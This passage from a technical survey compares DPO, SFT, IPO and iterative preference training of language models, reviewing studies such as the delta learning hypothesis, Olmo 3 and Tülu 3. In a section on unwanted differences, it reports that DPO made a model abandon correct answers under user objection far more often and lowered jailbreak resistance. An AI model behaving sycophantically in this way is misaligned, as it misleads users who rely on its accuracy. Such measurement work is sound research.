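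| Too few correct answers, or too few mistakes | On 500 prompts, compare accuracy on one sample with the share solved at least once in eight. A small gap leaves little to gain. | Accuracy stays flat, and about as many prompts turn from right to wrong as from wrong to right. |
| Badly chosen rejected answers | Compare the rejected answers' log-probability per token with that of fresh samples. For reasoning tasks, also find where the first mistake occurs in 50 wrong solutions. | The chosen answers' log-ratio falls while the margin grows, or the DPO loss drops quickly while fresh samples hardly change. |
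| Targets already strong | On 200 prompts, have a second judge compare each target with the best of 64 fresh samples. | Both arms level off early at the same win rate, while DPO's margin and KL divergence keep growing. |

The larger chemistry model shows the pattern in the second row. Between the teacher stage and the end of filtered imitation, 181 test reactions went from wrong to right and 164 went from right to wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

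In the running example, the rejected refund answer scored −1.9, and the eight answers averaged 0.59. The model wrote the rejected answer, and it is clearly worse than an ordinary sample, so neither the source of the rejected answers nor their similarity to ordinary samples gives a strong reason to expect a tie. The developer still needs to know whether the best of eight can be improved on much. Drawing 64 answers to each of 200 prompts takes 12,800 samples, about a sixth of the original 80,000. If the second judge rarely prefers the best of 64 to the best of eight, imitation already gets most of the available improvement, and searching for DPO settings is probably not worth the effort.

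## When the rejected answer adds something

SFT improves a model only if the target answers are better than what the model already writes. Otherwise, it leaves the quality of the model's answers unchanged or lowers it. A preference pair can still help, because DPO trains on the difference between two answers. Suppose the model's replies to refund questions deserve 7 out of 10, and a pair contains a 5 and a 3. Training the model to copy the 5 would make its replies worse. But whatever makes the 5 better than the 3, such as answering the question before quoting the policy, might also turn a 7 into an 8.

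Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, which they call the delta, can be enough on its own to improve a model. Under their hypothesis, preference training can take a model beyond the quality of the chosen answers even when SFT on those answers does not help.

### Pairs of weak answers

In their first test, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. They then trained two Llama 3 models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs. In a second test, the chosen answers were Llama 3.1 8B's own replies to 50,000 prompts, and the rejected ones came from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks.

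| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on weak chosen answers | 56.1 |
| DPO on weak pairs | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the same pairs reversed | 63.2 |

The gains of 0.6 and 0.4 points over the starting model are too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the benchmarks are short, with 164 problems in HumanEval+ and 541 in IFEval. If training changes whether the model is right on 10% of questions, the difference between its average scores before and after has a standard error of about 0.4 points. At 5%, the standard error is still 0.3. Neither figure includes variation between training seeds, which Geng and colleagues do not report for these runs.

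DPO's lead over SFT is much more secure, at 8.4 points on the weak pairs and 1.6 on the model's own answers. Training on reversed pairs, with the same texts and the same loss, scored 1.1 points lower than training on correctly ordered ones. On the weak pairs, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.2 points with DPO and lost 3.8 with SFT. These experiments therefore show that imitating such answers did not help. The evidence that DPO benefits from them comes mainly from larger experiments.

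How far the score drops under SFT depends on the learning rate as well as the data, since a low enough rate would have left the model at 63.9. Neither test filtered the model's own samples. SFT on one unfiltered answer per prompt is best-of-N with N = 1, and its win rate against the starting model can't exceed 50%. SFT on the best of eight answers would have been a stronger baseline for DPO.

### Three headings over two

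Geng and colleagues also ran a test that defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 16,384 examples with fixed numbers of headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts. Before training, its answers averaged 5.9 headings.

| Method | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
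| SFT | 9 | none used | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | none used | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | none used | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

No answer in the pairs had more than three headings, but after DPO the model averaged 81, turning almost every word into a heading. It had learned from the pairs to use more headings, and it extrapolated far beyond any example it had seen.

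The formula for DPO's ideal solution in the previous section explains why the chosen answers set no upper limit. Suppose the numbers of headings in the chosen and rejected answers follow Poisson distributions with means of 3 and 2. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for an answer with $k$ headings is then proportional to $1.5^k$, and a model that starts with a Poisson mean of 5.9 ends with a mean of

$$5.9\times1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

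That is about 9 headings at $\beta=1$, 13 at $\beta=0.5$ and 340 at $\beta=0.1$. Perfect imitation of the chosen answers would give 3 at any $\beta$. IPO would not necessarily prevent this runaway growth, because it limits only the margin between the two answers in a pair, and no pair contains an answer with 30 headings.

SFT on answers with nine headings also overshot, reaching 24.6 headings. But DPO overshot by far more, after training on answers that had fewer headings than the model was already writing.

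### Why two bad teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions. Each question is a random vector $x$ in $d$ dimensions. A model is a vector $\theta$ that outputs yes when $\langle\theta,x\rangle\ge0$, and the vector $\theta^*$ gives the correct answer to every question. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. At 36 degrees, for example, the model is right 80% of the time, because $1-36/180=0.8$.

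A student trains on labels from two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, the first more accurate than the second. Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label $y_c$ and lowers that of the worse teacher's label $y_r$. The update for one question is

$$\big(y_c-\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)x-\big(y_r-\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)x=(y_c-y_r)\,x.$$

The student's own prediction cancels, and questions on which the teachers agree contribute nothing. Averaged over all questions, the update points in the direction

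$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is the difference between the teachers' cosine similarities with $\theta^*$. It is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the better teacher, even if both are worse than the student.

The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors, which harm the student when they reinforce its own errors. When there are many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular to one another, so this rarely happens. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

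The proof guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. Training a little over twice as far removes the gain, and training indefinitely lowers accuracy to 57%, below that of either teacher. If the two teachers instead make errors in the same direction, the peak rises to 87.4%, because shared errors partly cancel in $v$. This may be a reason to take both answers from the same model family, as Geng and colleagues did in their larger experiments, though language models are far more complicated than this example.

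### Matching Tülu 3 without a strong model

Those experiments started from the SFT stage of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe built on Llama 3.1 8B. The original recipe collects answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. The evaluation scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

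| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | several stronger models | 63.0 |

A six-point gain is far too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The 0.4-point lead over the original data is best read as a tie, because about three quarters of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2 and the score of 63.4 comes from the best of five training seeds. Tülu 3's developers also picked their best seed, so the practice does not obviously favour one side, but it slightly inflates both scores.

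Qwen 2.5 3B, the "weak" model that generated the chosen answers, is weak on average but not at every skill. It scores 63.1% on MATH, twice the student's 31.2%, so the student's rise to 42.6% could be ordinary learning from a model that is better at maths. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, is a clearer case. Qwen scored only 64.0%, below the student's initial 71.3%, yet DPO raised the student to 78.6%.

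To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues trained a student model on answer pairs from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Scores after DPO rose with the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers up to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered mostly when the model that wrote them was much weaker than the student. SFT helped only when that model was stronger than the student, and the gain kept growing with its strength. But the best DPO run with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. The student had already had SFT on strong answers, which probably reduced the benefit of further SFT.

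A positive gap did not always improve the student. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. These runs showed likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect this does more harm when even the rejected answers are better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

### Olmo 3 at larger scale

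*Olmo 3* applied the same idea to reasoning models, using 200,000 prompts. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the score on all ten benchmarks in the comparison, while DPO raised it on seven. The table gives the average and the scores on four of the benchmarks.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 7 billion parameters | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
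| After SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| After DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| Author of the chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Author of the rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |

The model that wrote the chosen answers scores 13 points above the student, so this is not the case of two weak teachers. The developers suspect that the student's previous training data, which included reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, was even better than the chosen answers. An unsuitable learning rate or a change in the mix of prompts could also have contributed to the drop. Li's runs at 7 billion parameters are another example of a model with little left to gain from imitation, since SFT on reference solutions added almost nothing and DPO added eight points.

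The DPO gain is probably real. Repeated evaluations of 14 models had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.5 points per benchmark, which implies a standard deviation of only about 0.2 for an average of ten benchmarks. This does not cover variation between training runs, but the gain recurred. DPO raised the final 7-billion-parameter model's average from 70.1 to 72.7 and the 32-billion-parameter model's by about 1.9 points on the same ten benchmarks. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning, when the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it, in one run each.

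The developers' work on a version that answers without long reasoning gives the most direct evidence that the rejected answer matters. Their starting model averaged 51.9, and DPO on preference data from the previous Olmo generation raised it to 55.5. Using newer models to write the answers and a newer judge gave no improvement (55.4), probably because both answers in a pair were now good. Ensuring that some answers came from weak models raised the score to 56.3, and rejecting the worst answer in each set raised it to 57.4. Training on pairs with one answer from a large model and one from a small model gave 57.6 without a judge. Combining the two kinds of pair gave 60.4, although the BigBench-Hard benchmark accounts for more than two thirds of that last rise.

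Scores on AlpacaEval and the puzzle benchmark ZebraLogic stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the developers tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate. The logistic regression example has a similar peak, beyond which the teachers' errors outweigh the useful direction.

### Differences that nobody wanted

The chosen and rejected answers in real pairs differ in many ways at once, and DPO can extrapolate any of these differences. Length is the easiest to see. In a fifth of the *Olmo 3* pairs that were built from a large and a small model's answers, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

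Other differences can't be seen in any single pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* chat model, the DPO stage raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the pairs contained no overt examples of this behaviour. SFT on the same chosen answers produced less than half that rise. The model that wrote the chosen answers gives in much more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones, and DPO amplified this difference.

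DPO can also reduce safety. In the Tülu 3 experiments, DPO on the best weak pairs lowered average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues suspect the pair of models is the cause, since Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. That cannot fully explain the drop, because DPO on pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and its smaller partner also lowered resistance, to 82.0%, even though the 3B model is the harder of the two to jailbreak. DPO on Tülu 3's original pairs lowered it to 79.1%, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible.

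### Older comparisons

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they compared it with an imitation baseline, Preferred-FT. In their dialogue experiment, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's chosen answers. However, taking the best of 128 samples from the Preferred-FT model did about as well as DPO. The imitation model could therefore already produce answers of that quality, so another round of filtered imitation might have recovered part of DPO's lead.

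*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) used a similar control, continued SFT on the chosen answers, and even offline training on pairs did better. The paper's method drops the assumption that every answer has a single score, which fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The practical version is much closer to ordinary DPO. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) explains that it trains with the DPO loss on constructed pairs, using the current policy as the reference model in each round. The full method also samples new answers between rounds, so only the offline comparison bears on the value of the rejected answer.

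### Mixed results since

Later studies suggest that the size difference between two models does not reliably predict whether their answers make useful pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that, on reasoning, DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers paired with a 3-billion-parameter model's improved the student about as much as DPO on DeepSeek-R1 answers that a checker had marked right or wrong.

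*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports much smaller effects. Preference pairs from one large and one small model changed average scores by −0.14 to +0.82 points across its experiments. Mixing answers from a few such model pairs raised the average by 0.79 points in a setting where single model pairs raised it by 0.55 on average. Differences this small would need many training runs to confirm, but they are far below the six points in the Tülu 3 experiment.

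*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training on preference pairs made Qwen3-8B worse on the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue. The chosen answers came from a 7-billion-parameter search agent and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter agent. Training on these pairs lowered F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 1.3 points. In most of the pairs the researchers audited across the study, both answers were wrong, so checking correctness could not confirm that the larger model's answer was better.

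A run can also fail for a mundane reason. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO on *Olmo 3*'s reasoning pairs, which at first made the model less accurate. The model routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and a load-balancing mechanism spreads the tokens among them. With that mechanism on during DPO, the top expert changed for 54% of tokens. When the developers switched it off, the figure fell to 5%, and DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning.

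When DPO helps after SFT, it may mostly make the model more consistent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to produce formal reasoning that a program can check. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model solved another 25 that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model missed. The difference is statistically significant by McNemar's test but tiny as a share of the problems. At 27 billion parameters, DPO added 4.6 percentage points to the share of answers verified as correct, but only seven newly solved problems. *Olmo 3*, however, found that DPO broadened coverage by raising the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts.

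### Is it the chosen answer or the gap?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, which seems to contradict the findings above. Both can be true if their quality matters only up to a threshold near the student's level. In the Tülu 3 experiments, chosen answers from a model 11 points below the student gave a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 for answers from a model about as good as the student. Beyond that level, better chosen answers added little.

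The results also depend on the range of quality gaps tested. Rejected answers will appear to hardly matter in a study that widens an already large gap, because the benefit has levelled off, but they will appear to matter a great deal in one that starts with two nearly equal answers, as *Olmo 3*'s developers did with their updated data. The experiments are hard to place on one scale because Geng and colleagues measured gaps with GPT-4o's ratings, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used a reward model.

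The studies also differ in how many models wrote the answers. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the same small differences recur across thousands of pairs and their effects add up. In UltraFeedback, many models wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, so much of the difference between two answers varies from pair to pair. The choice of test may matter too, because one study relied heavily on AlpacaEval 2 and the other averaged 11 benchmarks. An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the chosen answers' quality relative to the student and the size of the gap between chosen and rejected answers, while keeping the tests and the models that write the answers the same.

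If a second judge in the running example finds the best-of-eight answers no better than the model's ordinary ones, the developer could try pairing one ordinary answer per prompt with an answer from a model a tenth of the size. This needs no judge for the training data and takes about 55 units of compute, compared with 114 for filtered imitation. The gain in the closest published test was only 0.4 points, so the developer should treat this as a low-compute trial and check the resulting answers for length, sycophancy and safety as well as quality.

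## When to sample new answers during training

In the running example, all 80,000 answers were sampled from the model before training. If training works, the model soon stops writing replies like the one that scored −1.9, and lowering that reply's probability further teaches it little. The model may also develop new faults that none of the 80,000 answers contain. New samples would expose those faults, but generating and judging a full set takes as much compute as the first set.

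### The procedure and its settings

Iterative DPO repeats the offline recipe with a newer model each time:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with the judge.
3. Pair the best answer to each prompt with the worst, or a correct answer with an incorrect one.
4. Train on the new pairs with DPO.
5. Use the trained model as the new sampling model and return to step 1.

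Filtered imitation can follow the same steps, keeping only the best answer at step 3 and training with SFT at step 4.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the schedule with $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the sampling model. Online training has $s=1$, and offline training never updates the sampling model. In the running example, one pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes about 156 steps, so $s=39$ gives four rounds of 2,500 prompts. With a larger $s$, the developer can generate a whole round of answers in parallel instead of stopping for new ones at every step.

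Training in more rounds doesn't require more samples. The four-round schedule uses each prompt once and generates the same 80,000 answers as the offline run. Resampling all 10,000 prompts in every round adds 96 units of sampling and judging each time.

The developer also decides whether to update the reference model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show what happens if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and solves its objective exactly. After $K$ rounds, the policy is

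$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. This is the solution of a single run with $\beta/K$. At $\beta=0.1$, an answer that scores 0.3 above another gains 3 nats on it in the first round and 9 nats after three, which multiplies its odds by about 8,100 instead of 20. With enough rounds, the policy collapses onto the top-scoring answer. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original model as the reference.

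Lanchantin and colleagues saw the opposite on mathematics. When the reference model was fixed, their online runs risked collapsing in answer length and accuracy, particularly at faster training speeds. The two findings are compatible because a short run stops well before the exact solution. Each round of updating the reference model loosens the penalty, so a developer who updates it should measure the KL divergence from the original model.

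The set of prompts that supply pairs changes between rounds even if nobody selects the prompts. Suppose a checker judges the answers, and one round of training raises the success rate from 0.9 to 0.95 on easy prompts and from 0.1 to 0.2 on hard ones. With eight samples per prompt, the share of easy prompts that supply a pair falls from 57% to 34%, while the share of hard prompts that do so rises from 57% to 83%.

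### Online IPO

At each step, online IPO draws two answers from the current policy, uses the judge to pick the better one and minimises the usual loss, $\big(h_\theta-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$. The gradient treats the sampled answers as fixed data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss for both its online and offline runs. The paper prints the target margin as $\beta/2$, but describes a larger $\beta$ as stronger regularisation, which fits $1/(2\beta)$ instead.

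The source of the answers changes the solution as well as the path to it. IPO rewards an answer for its chance of beating a random answer from the distribution that supplied the pairs. Online, that distribution is the policy itself, so the solution satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{p(y\succ\pi)/\tau}.$$

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that applying identity preference optimisation (IPO) to pairs of answers sampled from the current policy and labelled by a judge is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium of the judge's preferences through self-play. The paper also introduces IPO-MD, which samples answers from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

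For example, suppose the reference model gives a good answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 9% and a bad one 90%. The judge is always right and $\tau=0.1$. Offline, the good answer beats the reference model's answers 99.5% of the time and the mediocre one beats them 94.5% of the time, so the ideal margin between the two is only 0.5 nats. The trained policy gives the mediocre answer about 80% of the time and the good one only 15%.

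Online training increasingly compares the good answer with the mediocre one, and the good answer's probability rises to 66%. The mediocre answer gets 12% and the bad answer 22%, up from 6% offline. The bad answer gains because it and the mediocre answer now both lose to most of the policy's samples, so their win rates differ too little to offset the much higher probability the reference model gives the bad answer. Even so, the online policy would win about 67% of comparisons with the offline one.

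### How much resampling helps

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, using a checker to score the answers, and separately on chat prompts, using a reward model. Their offline arm, like the running example, used answers sampled once from the starting model. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

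| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| DPO, new sampling model every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| DPO, every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

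The two mathematics columns and the two chat columns come from different training runs. GPT-4o judged the chat answers. The paper's main chat table seems to have two columns swapped, so the AlpacaEval figures here use the order that matches a later table.

Updating the sampling model every 100 steps worked as well on mathematics as updating it at every step. All four methods that sampled new answers during training beat offline DPO by 2.4 to 3.2 points on NuminaMath's 1,980 test problems. The paper's error bars come from sampling each trained model 50 times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

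The gap on chat is much larger but harder to interpret. The models trained for 1,500 steps on only 1,000 prompts, about 47 passes over the data. The online model trained on new answers in each pass, while the offline model reused the same ones. Some of the gap may come from the number of different answers rather than from how recent they were. An arm with new samples from the *starting* model on each pass would have separated these two effects.

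Kim and colleagues also tested repeated training on old answers. They trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, either on-policy, with five rounds of new samples, or offline, with five epochs on the first round's samples. They ran each version five times. The offline model stopped improving after the first epoch and then got worse, while the on-policy model kept improving.

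In a separate chat experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Three epochs of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. The final lead of about 4 points is modest for a test with 805 prompts, and one round of on-policy DPO did no better than three epochs of off-policy DPO.

### Coverage of good answers

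Resampling has no obvious reason to help when the judge is a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that sampling from a policy cannot create new information about what people prefer. It also proves that online and offline training reach the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training is exact. Any gap in practice must come from something these assumptions leave out.

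Whether to sample new answers during training may depend partly on coverage, the extent to which the training answers include the kinds of answers a good policy would give. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), as summarised in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proves that DPO and IPO need better coverage than online methods, because offline data can't keep the policy close to the reference model on answers outside the dataset. For example, IPO's loss doesn't limit how much probability a pair of training answers can lose to other answers, and new samples would show which answers gained it.

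*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that this can't be the full explanation. Adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and methods such as SimPO do well on several benchmarks without a reference model.

Kim and colleagues give a different coverage argument, in which coverage improves during training. They measure coverage by a coefficient $C$, the largest ratio of a feature's variation under the target policy to its variation under the sampling policy. When $C$ is large, the sampled answers rarely differ in the ways that matter. Each round brings the policy closer to the target, which lowers $C$ and makes the next round's pairs more informative.

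An offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case to bring the policy's parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target. An on-policy learner needs about $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with the larger of $C$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $R$ is an upper bound on the distance to the target. Ignoring constants, if $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the offline learner needs 100,000 pairs and the on-policy learner needs about four rounds of 2,500 pairs.

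The proof assumes a simple class of policies and a judge that labels every new pair according to the true preferences. Under these assumptions, new labels add information, unlike labels from a reward model trained on the original pairs. The running example is closer to the proof's setting if its judge is a checker or was trained on other data. Both learners still need about $C$ pairs before they can learn much, so resampling helps little at first when the model almost never gives a good answer.

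Kim and colleagues also show that carefully designed offline data could replace most of the rounds. In their theory, drawing half of each batch from a distribution computed before training guarantees convergence in two rounds. They don't test this on a language model.

### Data, loss and scale

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations with the IPO loss on four public preference datasets. They relabelled the datasets using an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, then used the relabelled data either to train a policy offline or to train a smaller preference model that judged the online policy's samples. Most policies had 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better answers, even though they had tried more settings for offline training.

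One test of coverage trained a new model on all the pairs from an online run, but in random order. Training in the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. With the order shuffled, most of the online advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Chat Arena, the model trained on shuffled data came close to online performance. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest model.

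Better answers did not help much either, as offline training on pairs written by the final online policy improved the starting model only slightly. The squeezing effect described earlier may explain both results, because the starting model rarely writes such good answers.

The gap also persisted with a loss closer to SFT and with larger policies. Sampling the answers from a model close to the starting policy did improve offline training. The running example already does this, so studies whose offline arm uses a public dataset overstate how much it would gain from a second round.

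### Negative gradients

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) groups on-policy sampling with the negative gradient, the term that lowers the probability of bad answers. It analyses both on small illustrative problems and full-size language models, and describes them as mode-seeking, meaning they concentrate probability on some of the high-scoring answers instead of spreading it over everything in the data. Minimising the backward KL divergence in BOND has the same effect.

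*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* credits the same paper with the argument that online training helps most when the highest-scoring answers lie outside the preference data. Offline DPO has a negative gradient but no fresh samples, and offline imitation has neither. If fresh samples can partly substitute for a negative gradient, and vice versa, resampling should help imitation more than it helps DPO. Repeated imitation would then compete better with DPO than the offline results suggest.

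### Judging is easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that a rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a rule for writing one. If so, a reward model can learn the simple rule from a limited number of pairs, and online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while offline DPO has to search among all policies.

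The main experiment in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used Pythia models, the forum-post summarisation task and the DPO loss throughout. For each prompt, the researchers drew 25 summaries from the current model and paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. The paper reports win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, across three seeds.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion |
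|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the public dataset | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on the starting model's samples | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the public dataset, then on the new model's samples | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The paper calls the fourth row online, but its samples come from the starting model and never change, so it corresponds to the offline arm of the running example. Switching to the model's own answers gained about six points at both sizes. For the smaller model, the last row beats two epochs on the dataset by 7.1 points, so sampling after the first stage helped more than repeating that stage. But for the larger model, the two-stage version did no better than a single stage on the starting model's samples.

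A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing a second round. GPT-4o had labelled the original pairs, which all came from the starting model. Training on the starting model's samples relabelled by a reward model roughly matched offline DPO, as expected, but sampling from the DPO model and training again still improved the win rate.

The paper then reports two experiments designed to make writing a good summary as easy as judging one. When summaries were limited to two words, a round of online DPO improved on the offline model by at most about one point. It made no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows it can write a good summary just as easily.

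These results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out the others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A learned reward model probably predicts ROUGE-L badly on new prompts, and an inaccurate reward model would remove the advantage of online training, which is a simpler explanation than the hypothesis. Tripling the number of prompts barely improved results, which is evidence against the idea that online training does better only because it has more data.

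### A separate preference model

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute much of the gap between offline and iterative alignment to the reward model. They labelled Anthropic's dialogue data with a known reward function, so they could measure how well each method recovered the true preferences. A separate reward model predicted these preferences more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO policy trained on the same pairs from the same starting point. It was also better at picking out the best and worst of up to 16 new answers.

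The researchers offer a structural explanation. The reward model adds one layer that returns a single number, while DPO represents preferences through the probabilities of every token in both answers. When they flipped labels at random, the DPO-style model could memorise the false labels, but the reward model could not.

Their method, DP3O, uses this advantage without sampling any new answers. It trains a reward model on the pairs and uses its predicted probability $q$ that the chosen answer is better as a soft label:

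$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta h_\theta).$$

The full method mixes this loss with ordinary DPO. The soft label keeps the ideal margin finite, as disagreement among labels does in ordinary DPO.

The table gives results for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The win rate is an average over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the dataset's chosen answers.

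| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | not reported |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | not reported |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but it closes only half of the 9.4-point gap. It does take 42% less time. Fresh samples could account for the other half. Iterative DPO normally gives each round a different share of the prompts, which may be why its first round was so weak and why it didn't overtake offline DPO until the third.

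Adding soft labels to the running example would take almost no extra work because the judge has already scored every answer. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, the refund pair scoring 2.1 and −1.9 gets a soft label of $\sigma(4.0)=98\%$, and a pair scoring 2.1 and 1.8 gets 57%. The first label is close to certain, so I expect soft labels to help less on best-versus-worst pairs than on ordinary preference data.

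### The missing control: repeated imitation

None of the experiments so far shows that a developer who wants several rounds should use DPO. They mostly compare DPO on old answers with DPO on new ones. A fair test would cross both choices:

| | Answers sampled once | Answers resampled each round |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best answer | offline imitation | repeated imitation |
| DPO on the best and worst answers | offline DPO | iterative DPO |

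If iterative DPO beats offline imitation, the gain could come from the rejected answers, the fresh samples or both. Only the second column can show whether the rejected answers still help when both methods use fresh samples.

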